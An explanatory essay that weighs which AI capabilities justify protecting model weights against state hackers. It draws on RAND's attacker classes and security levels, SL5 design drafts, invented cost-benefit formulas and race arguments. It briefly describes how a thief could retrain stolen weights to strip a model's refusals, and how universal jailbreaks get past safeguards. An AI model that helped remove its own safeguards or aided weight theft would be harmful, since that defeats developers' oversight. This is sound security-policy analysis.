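# Which AI capabilities should trigger protection against state attackers

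## Model weights, attackers and security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of the files that store them can run or modify the model without the company that developed it, which makes the weights worth stealing. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the American companies behind several of the most capable models, can keep most criminals away from the files with very good corporate security. Keeping out a powerful state's intelligence service costs far more and slows research, and the strictest protection requires buildings and chips that do not exist yet.

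Not every model justifies that expense, so companies and policymakers try to tie the degree of protection to what a model can do. A trigger is a condition that, once met, requires a higher level of security. The four main candidates are help with biological or chemical weapons, the automation of AI research, autonomous cyber offence (a model that attacks computer systems without a person guiding each step), and a model's general strategic value to a state's military, economy or science. Comparing them requires some idea of what each level of security is meant to stop and how much it costs.

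The common terms for attackers and security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. The report sorts attackers into five classes and protection into five matching levels. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, security professionals and senior staff of AI companies.

### What a thief gains

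Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, vast amounts of data and considerable expertise. RAND cites estimates of training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024. A rival reproducing the model must assemble everything that went into the training, while a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and knowledge of the architecture, which is how the network that uses the weights is arranged. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the files.

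Most of the safeguards around a commercial model operate on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and answers, log them, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy of the model on other machines avoids all of these. The copy does keep the training that makes the model refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further and weaken or remove its refusals. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, likewise states that hostile actors could run stolen models without some of the safety mechanisms and without any supervision by the developers.

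The developer also cannot undo the theft. A bank can cancel a stolen card, but a copied model needs no further contact with its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. The original also stays where it was, so the victim may not notice the theft for a long time. According to RAND, most intrusions by states and similar attackers last for years before they are discovered. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND's security scheme excludes open-weight models because guarding any particular copy achieves nothing once the developer has published the weights.

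Weights are at least a practical thing to guard. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and can set off alarms, whereas an engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in memory. And few people need the file itself. Customers need answers, and most researchers can work through an interface that lets them use the model without reading out its numbers. (The theft of research ideas is a separate problem, which matters most where AI systems do AI research.)

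### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers' operations into five classes called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The class depends on the operation rather than on who runs it, so a skilled hacker group that uses the same attack on targets across the internet is in a low class for that operation, and one state can run operations in several classes at once. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, should stop operations in the class with the same number and in all lower classes.

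| Class | Typical operations | Matching level, with examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones | SL1: access controls, multifactor authentication, standard commercial security products |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups making a moderate effort | SL2: weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, mandatory outside reviews |
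| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: few people with access, copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: isolated storage, limits enforced in hardware, four independent layers |
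| OC5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that of Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The researchers based the security levels on a list of 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-in. They looked for evidence that each had worked in the real world. Experts then helped to rate, on a scale of one to five, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. The researchers assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack, and adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation. They rated eight of the 38 attacks as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company can have excellent defences against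 criminals and none against those eight.

Each security level describes a whole system, because strong protection in one place does not make up for weakness in another. If a company forgets a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, attackers can steal that copy however well the first is protected. A company therefore cannot reach a level by adopting only the more convenient measures on its list. RAND offers the lists as a rough guide for security teams, not as a standard for certifying companies.

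### The two steps above SL3

"Protection against states" can mean protection against OC4 or OC5 operations. OC4 covers operations that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

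A state that already has a stock of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about) spends little extra to use them against one more company. RAND therefore warns against judging security by the price of a break-in, since an exploit that would cost $500,000 to buy or develop may cost an intelligence service almost nothing to reuse. A developer can thus face an OC4 operation without being especially important to anyone. For an OC5 operation, a government must decide that the target deserves people and money it could have used elsewhere.

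The definitions also offer less assurance at higher levels. An SL4 system can "likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Even a small chance of success adds up when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of fifty independent attempts had a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

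At SL3 the main work is to reduce the number of people and programs with access to the weights, and to assume that an attacker may already be inside. SL4 keeps these measures but stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, because an attacker with enough zero-days can take over either. Physical devices enforce the rules there instead. One such device limits the rate of outgoing data. A model's answers are short and its weights are enormous, so a low limit can let answers through while greatly slowing the theft of the weights, even by an intruder who controls every computer behind the device. At 100 kilobytes a second, again an illustrative figure, one terabyte would take nearly four months. But a service with millions of users sends out a lot of legitimate text, and the limit has to leave room for it. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some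 thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary use.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside its own protected area, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. The security team needs experience dealing with intelligence agencies and must be able to find zero-days itself. The company has to vet its investors, periodically test its employees' integrity and prioritize preventing leaks over its other goals.

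SL5 goes further by requiring that, except where the model is in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection and nobody goes near them unsupervised. The company must make its own hardware and software or get them from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It also called for new research into how a company could serve a model to customers and still meet SL5. Until someone does that research, SL5 suits a model used inside the company better than one the public can use.

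### What the upper levels cost

The most detailed account of SL5 so far is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit that brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It aims to make SL5 an option for developers by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could activate it within six months of choosing to.

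Their design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone is an air-gapped network, one with no external connection, on which researchers develop, train and use models. The inner zone, within that network, consists of "weight enclaves", the only systems with direct access to the protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Bandwidth across the enclave's boundary is physically limited, and anything too large for that limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. The rooms follow the American government's rules for handling its most sensitive intelligence, with no wireless devices, shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and windows only where safety codes require them. Two people with the highest grade of vetting must be present at all times.

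The first version of the standard concentrates on requirements with long lead times, because a company can rewrite its access rules quickly but cannot quickly put up a shielded building, set up a vetting organisation or change the design of a chip. Chips are probably the hardest case, since security features take years to develop and a customer has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still settling the architecture. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still relied on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs were not meant to resist physical attack. A developer that starts on SL5 only after a dangerous capability appears will hold the model for years without that protection.

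*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The estimate is for government-owned facilities run jointly with industry and comes without a breakdown, so it indicates an order of magnitude, not a budget for any one company. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model while defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Nevo doubts that companies will close this gap unprompted. They bear only part of the harm from theft or sabotage, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not.

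The burden on research is harder to quantify, and the experts disagree about it most. Under the 2026 draft, researchers could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave, although the outer network allows rapid experiments. Training one model across several distant sites, which involves constantly exchanging data, might become infeasible. Some experts RAND consulted said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

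Those experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2, but less on each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most of the best state operations never become public, so there is little evidence to settle the matter, and RAND suspects that its own ratings understate the threat. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgement, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues also do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a leading state.

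### Where protection stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report independently. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched the two companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she proposed isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. These remedies are much the same as RAND's, and Mehta adds that they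 could slow model development.

Anthropic disputed the report's characterisation of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, since an outsider can miss controls that a company keeps confidential. RAND's own experts also could not agree on exactly what SL3 should contain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) pointed out that the rating applied to the labs and not to particular models, which makes it coarse. It is therefore uncertain whether either company is slightly above or below SL3.

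Anthropic has conceded that it cannot reliably stop a capable state. According to Faisal, its August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company said its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough and that no frontier developer met that bar, though it was investing heavily to get there. Some of that investment is in staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that the labs were recruiting from the American intelligence services, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA.

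## What a capability must show to justify defence against states

An if-then trigger lets a company put off expensive protection until a model needs it, but the company commits in advance to what it will do then. The condition can be based on the computing power used in training, what the model can do, the harm that might follow, or how people will use the model.

### Kinds of threshold

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest of these to measure, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, nevertheless recommends compute only as a first filter (*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A compute threshold catches large models with no dangerous abilities and misses small ones that have them. It also goes out of date as training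 becomes more efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with an eighth of the compute.

A risk threshold sets a maximum acceptable probability and size of harm, much as aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures per flight hour. This kind of threshold comes closest to what people care about. But aviation has decades of records and well-understood ways of failing, while the Forum considers reliable risk estimates for AI too hard to make at present.

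Outcome thresholds start from an intolerable event and work backwards. Evaluators describe scenarios that would lead to it, then test whether the model would make one of them possible when existing tools would not. Meta adopted this approach in February 2025. The approach accounts for what attackers can already do, but it covers only the scenarios someone has thought of.

Most companies use capability thresholds, which are defined by something a model can do or help someone do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in nine of twelve company policies. The Forum regards them as a compromise, since capability is a better indicator of danger than compute and is easier to measure than risk.

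The Forum's main reservation is that a capability threshold can fail to reflect how people will use the system. Companies therefore often add a second test of whether the safeguards around a planned release reduce the risk enough. That test works for a release, but it doesn't cover theft because the thief decides how to use the stolen model. A trigger for weight security should therefore depend on what the model can do without its refusals, even if the developer plans only narrow uses for it.

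Even a well-chosen capability threshold does not measure risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that a company that only checks whether a model has crossed a threshold cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. A developer deciding whether to pay for defence against states therefore needs more than evidence that a model has crossed a threshold.

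### The argument every trigger relies on

Whatever the capability, the case for going beyond SL3 has five premises:

1. A state would want the capability.
2. It would try to get it by stealing the weights.
3. SL3 would fail to stop the theft, and a higher level probably would stop it.
4. The theft would add harm beyond what the state could do, or get, anyway.
5. That harm, allowing for how likely it is, exceeds the cost of the extra protection.

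A capability should trigger protection against states only if they have a reason to target that capability in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones and expensive to develop, which makes them attractive to states, but this applies to leading models in general. A state has no reason to steal a model for its capability if it already has one that does the job equally well, or if it lacks the chips to run the stolen model at a useful scale. A state may also prefer damaging a rival's model to copying it. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives both to acquire automated AI research and to keep rivals from having it, so their draft standard covers tampering and disruption as well as theft.

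A capability justifies defence against states only if a state would try to steal it. Intelligence services have more targets than good teams. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and AI developers would have been competing with foreign militaries and weapons programmes for that capacity. Cost is unlikely to deter a state, however. A standard state operation (OC4) involves up to about 100 experienced people for a year and a budget of up to $10 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. A cheaper route to the same capability, such as hiring the people who built it, would be better evidence that a state wouldn't attempt theft. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft would be weak evidence of this, because the best state operations rarely come to light. An ordinary breach is also weak evidence that a state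 would try to steal a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, but an intruder in a company's email may have no interest in its models.

The case for defending against states assumes that they can beat SL3 but not the next level. This premise fails if SL3 already stops every attacker or if no higher level can seriously hinder a state, and some of RAND's experts held each view. Former intelligence officers could help settle the question by attacking an SL3 system and then an SL4 one in realistic exercises. If they succeeded about equally often against both, the premise would be false.

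The higher security level does not have to be impenetrable. The forum post *implications of the ai security gap* argues that the level matters even for a company that cannot withstand top state operations. But getting halfway to the next level may bring much less than half the benefit, because a state needs only one way in. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage writes that adopting every measure at once would be quite disruptive, so companies raise their security bit by bit, as far as they think they can. He does not expect this to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing the extremely powerful systems he thinks will exist very soon.

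The harm a theft adds depends on what the attacker could do with the stolen model that it could not do without it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a similar comparison for published weights, and its reasoning also applies to stolen ones. Suppose a model is worth *q* to an actor that would otherwise find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that the actor still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), so the model adds q × e^(−λt) to the actor's expected capability at that date. Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries is λ = 0.95, an assumed value that implies an average wait of just over a year. The model then adds 39 per cent of its full worth after one year and 15 per cent after two. For an opportunistic criminal with almost no prospect of a substitute, λ is near zero and the model keeps nearly all its added worth.

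Commey's λ combines all the routes to a substitute, including theft. Anyone using it to decide whether to guard a model has to leave out theft of that model, because otherwise the ease of stealing it would count as a reason not to protect it. The substitute must also match the capability in question. Commey notes that one model can replace another for finding software flaws without being able to carry out an intrusion on its own.

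The strongest evidence that stealing a model would not add harm is that anyone can already download a comparable one. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that open-weight models are already powerful enough for many attackers' purposes, so it is not practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI. He estimates that the best Chinese models have historically trailed the leading American ones by about six months to a year. If that holds, a theft would advance China's government by only months, unless the gap in the stolen capability is unusually large.

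Companies disagree about what to compare a model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, with a moving one that includes newer tools. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft included the open-weight models available at the time. With a fixed baseline, a model can remain above the threshold after everyone has access to something just as good. A moving baseline suits decisions about theft better, because guarding one model protects nobody if the same abilities are freely available elsewhere. However, it can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model may add too little to cross the threshold even though together they add a great deal.

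Neither baseline quite fits a state, because a state already has its own laboratories and classified programmes. A developer usually cannot see these, but the developer's government may be able to, which is a good reason to involve that government in setting this kind of trigger.

**The protection must be worth its burdens.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection for research ideas would require, but deliberately leave the organisations concerned to judge whether it is worth having. Protecting weights requires buildings and guards, and it also slows research and restricts legitimate users. Commey warns that restricting access to a model can delay defenders more than the sophisticated adversaries it is aimed at. Protection is also not justified if a less burdensome measure, such as fixing vulnerable software, would prevent the same harm.

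### A formula and an invented example

The premises can be combined in a simple formula. It is only an illustration, and nobody has reliable values to put into it:

**Yearly benefit = the sum, over attacker classes, of attempts per year × fall in the chance of success × added harm per success**

Murray and colleagues similarly break down the yearly harm from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage.

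Suppose that moving from SL3 to SL4 would cost a developer and its users $500 million a year, and that only two attackers matter. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of success at SL3 | 2% | 40% |
| Chance of success at SL4 | 1% | 15% |
| Added harm per success | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly benefit of SL4 | $100 million | $1 billion |

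The state contributes 2 × 0.25 × $2 billion, or $1 billion. Adding the criminal group's $100 million brings the total to $1.1 billion, so SL4 is worth its cost. It would not be worth its cost against the criminal group alone, because SL3 already stops nearly all of that group's attempts.

Now suppose the state is close to building an equivalent model. SL4 is no longer worth its cost once the added harm from a state theft drops below $800 million, since the state's contribution is then less than $400 million. If the original $2 billion reflected a one-year lead, and harm is proportional to the lead, SL4 breaks even at a lead of a little under five months. The decision can therefore change even when the model and its test results stay the same.

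The formula counts each success as a separate loss, although a state that already has the weights gains little by stealing them again. The chance of at least one success in the year is a more accurate measure. For the state, that chance falls from 64 per cent at SL3 to about 28 per cent at SL4. The total benefit is then roughly $810 million, which still exceeds the cost. With ten state attempts a year, the chance would fall only from over 99 per cent to about 80 per cent. More attempts make theft more likely, but beyond a certain point they reduce the value of a partial improvement in security.

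In the simple formula, halving any of the three factors for the state halves its contribution, so a premise's importance depends on how wrong its estimate could be. In this example, the state's chance of success cannot fall by more than 40 percentage points, because it starts at 40%. Added harm could be anywhere from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one kind of attack, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, including the number of attempts and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. I expect the added harm from state theft to be even harder to estimate, and the answer depends on it most.

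Only a much larger harm would justify the step to SL5. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. If the cost were $20 billion spread over ten years, a top-priority state operation came once every five years, and SL5 cut its chance of success by 40 percentage points, the added harm would have to exceed $25 billion per theft. The Frontier Model Forum places catastrophic risks at about that scale of damage.

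### Severe capabilities and harmless-looking ones

A capability can be dangerous but give a state little reason to steal it. Rescorla recalls an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed plausible nuclear weapons from published literature alone. Getting the nuclear material is much harder, so a model that explained basic bomb design would add almost nothing to an established nuclear weapons programme. Help with a known chemical weapon might matter a great deal to a terrorist group but very little to a government that employs its own chemists. Such a capability can justify SL3 but not SL4, unless the state is likely to pass the weights on or lose them to someone else.

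It matters, then, whose abilities a threshold describes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes two weapons thresholds from Anthropic's policy at the time. One concerned significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the other concerned substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". Only the second describes something a state would gain by using the model.

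The reverse case is a model that has no special knowledge of weapons but is very good at designing chips or running AI experiments. An evaluator looking for dangerous instructions in its answers would find none. A criminal group without a large data centre could do little with the model's research ability, but a rival state with enough chips could run thousands of copies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. In the formula, the added harm would be near zero if the criminal group stole the model and could be enormous if the state did, provided that a rival's progress counts as harm at all.

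## Preventing misuse and denying rivals a lead

Whether a rival's progress counts as harm depends on why the weights are protected. Developers and governments give two main reasons, often together. One is to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The other is to deny a rival state the lead by stopping it from matching the developer's model sooner than it could through its own work.

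The danger of misuse depends on a model's absolute capabilities, so a terrorist group with a model that can design pathogens is dangerous even if the developer has since built a better one. A developer's lead, however, is relative to its rivals. If a rival steals a model, the developer may regain most of its lead by finishing a much stronger one a year later.

The effect of a theft also depends on who the thief is. If a rival's intelligence service copies the weights and shares them only with its own researchers, the attempt to deny the rival a lead has failed, but no terrorist has gained anything. If a criminal gang steals the same weights, it could misuse them, but the lead is intact unless the rival gets a copy. A single theft can also defeat both purposes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen research ideas could save an adversary years of work and that some could also make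 dangerous capabilities easier to obtain, and the same applies to stolen weights.

### What each purpose requires

A simple view is that preventing misuse requires SL3 and denying rivals a lead requires SL4 or SL5. RAND's classes support this view, with terrorists and crime syndicates in OC3 and intelligence agencies above them. The forum essay *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* also separates criminals from states, calling it "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult" to defend an AI project against ordinary cybercriminals and extremely difficult to defend it against a state. If this view is right, a developer worried only about terrorism never needs SL4.

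Some misuse may not even justify all of SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in May 2025 the company stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders for models that help novices make known weapons. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's refusals on many topics, was more likely to cause this than theft. This is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private, but a thief who publishes them also gives many people an unguarded model. Although the developer can fix a jailbreak, it cannot recall weights once they are published.

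The simple view also assumes that non-state attackers stay in OC3. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. RAND classifies operations, not organisations, so a developer would need SL4 to stop a gang that used AI to mount an attack of OC4 quality. Some misuse also involves a more capable team than a few novices. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic considers a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and recommends security roughly in line with SL4.

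These points slightly weaken the simple view. A more serious problem is that terrorists can get the weights from a state that has already stolen them, instead of stealing them from the developer.

### Onward transfer

A model stolen by a state may spread to others. A second thief may break into the state's servers, or an official may sell a copy. The government may give a copy to an armed group it supports, or publish the weights to embarrass the victim. It may also pass the model to a domestic company that trains an open-weight model on its outputs, which would release much of the capability without the original weights. Through any of these routes, people whom SL3 kept out of the developer's network could get the model or much of its capability.

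The benefit formula can include this if the added harm of a state theft has two parts:

**Added harm per state theft = D + p × M**

Here *D* is the harm from the state's own use of the model, including any loss of lead. *M* is the added harm if a non-state actor gets the weights, and *p* is the chance that one gets them while it still has no model as good. Someone who cares only about misuse by non-state actors can set *D* to zero but still has to count *p* × *M*.

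Take the invented developer from the previous section, for which SL4 costs an extra $500 million a year. A criminal group makes ten attempts a year and a state makes two, and SL4 cuts their chances of success by 1 and 25 percentage points. Suppose that *D* is zero and *M* is $2 billion. Stopping the criminal group's own thefts is then worth 10 × 0.01 × $2 billion, or $200 million a year. Stopping the state's thefts is worth 2 × 0.25 × *p* × $2 billion, or *p* × $1 billion. SL4 pays for itself if *p* is at least 30 per cent. With other values of *M*, the answer changes quickly:

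| Added harm if a non-state actor gets the weights (*M*) | Yearly value of stopping the criminal group directly | Chance of onward transfer (*p*) at which SL4 pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | 80% |
| $2 billion | $200 million | 30% |
| $3 billion | $300 million | 13% |
| $5 billion | $500 million | 0% |

If *M* is very large, the direct threat from criminals is enough to justify SL4 even without transfer from states, whereas if *M* is small, only near-certain onward transfer would justify it. For values in between, the answer depends on how likely onward transfer is. With these numbers, the state becomes a more important source of misuse than criminals once *p* exceeds 20 per cent, whatever the value of *M*.

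The chance of transfer, *p*, also depends on how long non-state actors would otherwise have to wait for a model as good as the stolen one. If that wait is *T* years and transfers happen at a constant rate of *h* per year, then *p* = 1 − e^(−hT). At an assumed rate of 10 per cent a year, *p* is under 10 per cent if open-weight models catch up within a year, and 39 per cent if they take five. The risk of onward transfer is therefore a weak reason to protect a capability that everyone will soon be able to download, but a much stronger one if the capability stays out of open-weight models for years, perhaps because developers deliberately keep it out.

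Past breaches provide some evidence about *h*, but not enough to give it a numerical value. Even the best intelligence services lose secrets. RAND cites press accounts of a severe breach at the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, and of a trove of CIA hacking tools that reached WikiLeaks. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit known as EternalBlue. Within a month the WannaCry ransomware had used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organizations, and in June the NotPetya attack used it too. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Ordinary criminals also used the exploit, but two other states did the most conspicuous damage with it.

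The NSA had made that tool itself, so the case shows that states lose secrets but is weaker evidence of what thieves do with them. A better comparison is the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from a European uranium-enrichment consortium in the 1970s. The theft served Pakistan's weapons programme and later led to his network's sales of centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The first of these sales came more than a decade after the theft, and the known customers were governments. By contrast, there is no public sign that a hacking group linked to China passed NSA tools to criminals, although the security company Symantec reported in 2019 that the group had been using them at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them.

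In biology, the closest precedent involves an insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one person was able to take a dangerous material out of a state programme.

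These cases make it hard to set *p* at zero. They also suggest that the next holder is more likely to be another government than a terrorist group, and that transfer can take longer than a model's useful life. But they are a biased sample, since nobody can count the stolen secrets that the thief never passed on. Weights also differ from centrifuges because Khan's customers needed precision parts and years of engineering, while weights can be copied almost for free and the copy works as well as the original.

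### Whether to deny a rival the lead

Denying a lead makes sense only against a state that could make use of the weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI, judges that several powers have probably penetrated the leading labs. It singles out China because China also has the engineers, the energy and, for now, the chips to compete. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025), an American defence magazine, describes the concern that China would gain military and economic superiority and "a strategic monopoly on global power" if it developed advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the United States. The essay adds that China might develop AGI largely on its own, in which case protecting American weights would not stop it.

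Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a fuller argument in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China, but worried that China would steal a model that could do AI research just as such models were about to speed up progress enormously. In his view, China could use it to catch up at once, even from far behind. Both countries would then race towards superintelligence, and neither could risk stopping for safety. Aschenbrenner therefore values a lead partly because it gives time for safety work. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months making sure its systems were safe, but a lead of one or two months would be too short for that.

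A lead provides this safety margin only if the leader is willing to use it up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, doubts that a voluntary safety policy would make any frontier company slow down much on its own. Anthropic does promise in the policy to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But that condition covers American competitors as well as Chinese ones. If three companies in California are a month apart, a two-year lead over China gives none of them much reason to wait. Denying China the weights would give American companies more time, but they might use it to race each other.

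Security might also use up more of a developer's lead than it saves. Aschenbrenner answers that keeping a lead while working at 90 per cent speed is better than losing the whole lead to theft. This assumes that theft is certain without the extra security and impossible with it, and that the slowdown is only 10 per cent. If a developer instead has a 12-month lead that a theft would wipe out, and better security cuts the chance of theft over two years by 40 percentage points, the security saves an expected 4.8 months of lead. A 10 per cent slowdown over those two years loses 2.4 months, which is less than the security saves, but a 25 per cent slowdown loses 6 months, which is more.

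People's estimates fall on both sides of that line. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed programmes within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Aschenbrenner replies that starting early is less painful than a sudden crackdown, and that the burden hurts a company much less if its competitors share it. The second point is the stronger one for American companies racing each other, but sharing the burden would not reduce the time lost to China.

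The more decisive a state thinks a model is, the more likely it is to make stealing it a top priority. That moves the attack from OC4 to OC5, so SL4 may not be enough to protect a lead worth denying. A security expert quoted by Aschenbrenner thought that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme, if this were its first priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance down to single digits. Denying a lead therefore tends to require SL5, whereas preventing onward transfer may require only SL4, because it involves many states making more routine attempts.

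A different strategy, which its supporters call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), relies on deterrence between the great powers. Each power threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, so nobody expects such a bid to succeed. Because the great powers share an interest in stopping terrorists, they would also track advanced chips and protect the weights of the most capable models from rogue actors, much as they control nuclear materials.

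This gives a developer strong reasons to prevent misuse and weaker ones to keep a great power from catching up. But it is in tension with SL5, which is supposed to stop sabotage as well as theft, because rivals cannot deter a project they cannot sabotage. If the developer leaves enough of an opening for sabotage, a rival may use it to copy the weights, and the risk of onward transfer returns. Deterrence also requires each government to recognise a bid for dominance in time, which is difficult when the evidence is software running inside someone else's data centre.

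Other critics object to seeking a lead at all. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, argues that describing AI as a national security contest helps to create one. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied why governments did so little in the twentieth century to eliminate threats to humanity's survival. He concluded that they repeatedly put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity as a whole. On this view, a government that secures its models to stay ahead signals to its rivals that they should fear being behind.

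The objection is strongest when the purpose of security is to preserve one country's lead. It is weaker against security in general, because intelligence services already know that a leading model is worth having, and leaving the weights exposed would not make them trust the developer. But the same security measures can also serve to keep weapons knowledge from spreading, and rivals will care which purpose they serve. Rivals could accept the goal of preventing the spread of weapons knowledge, and even adopt it themselves, without accepting another country's lead.

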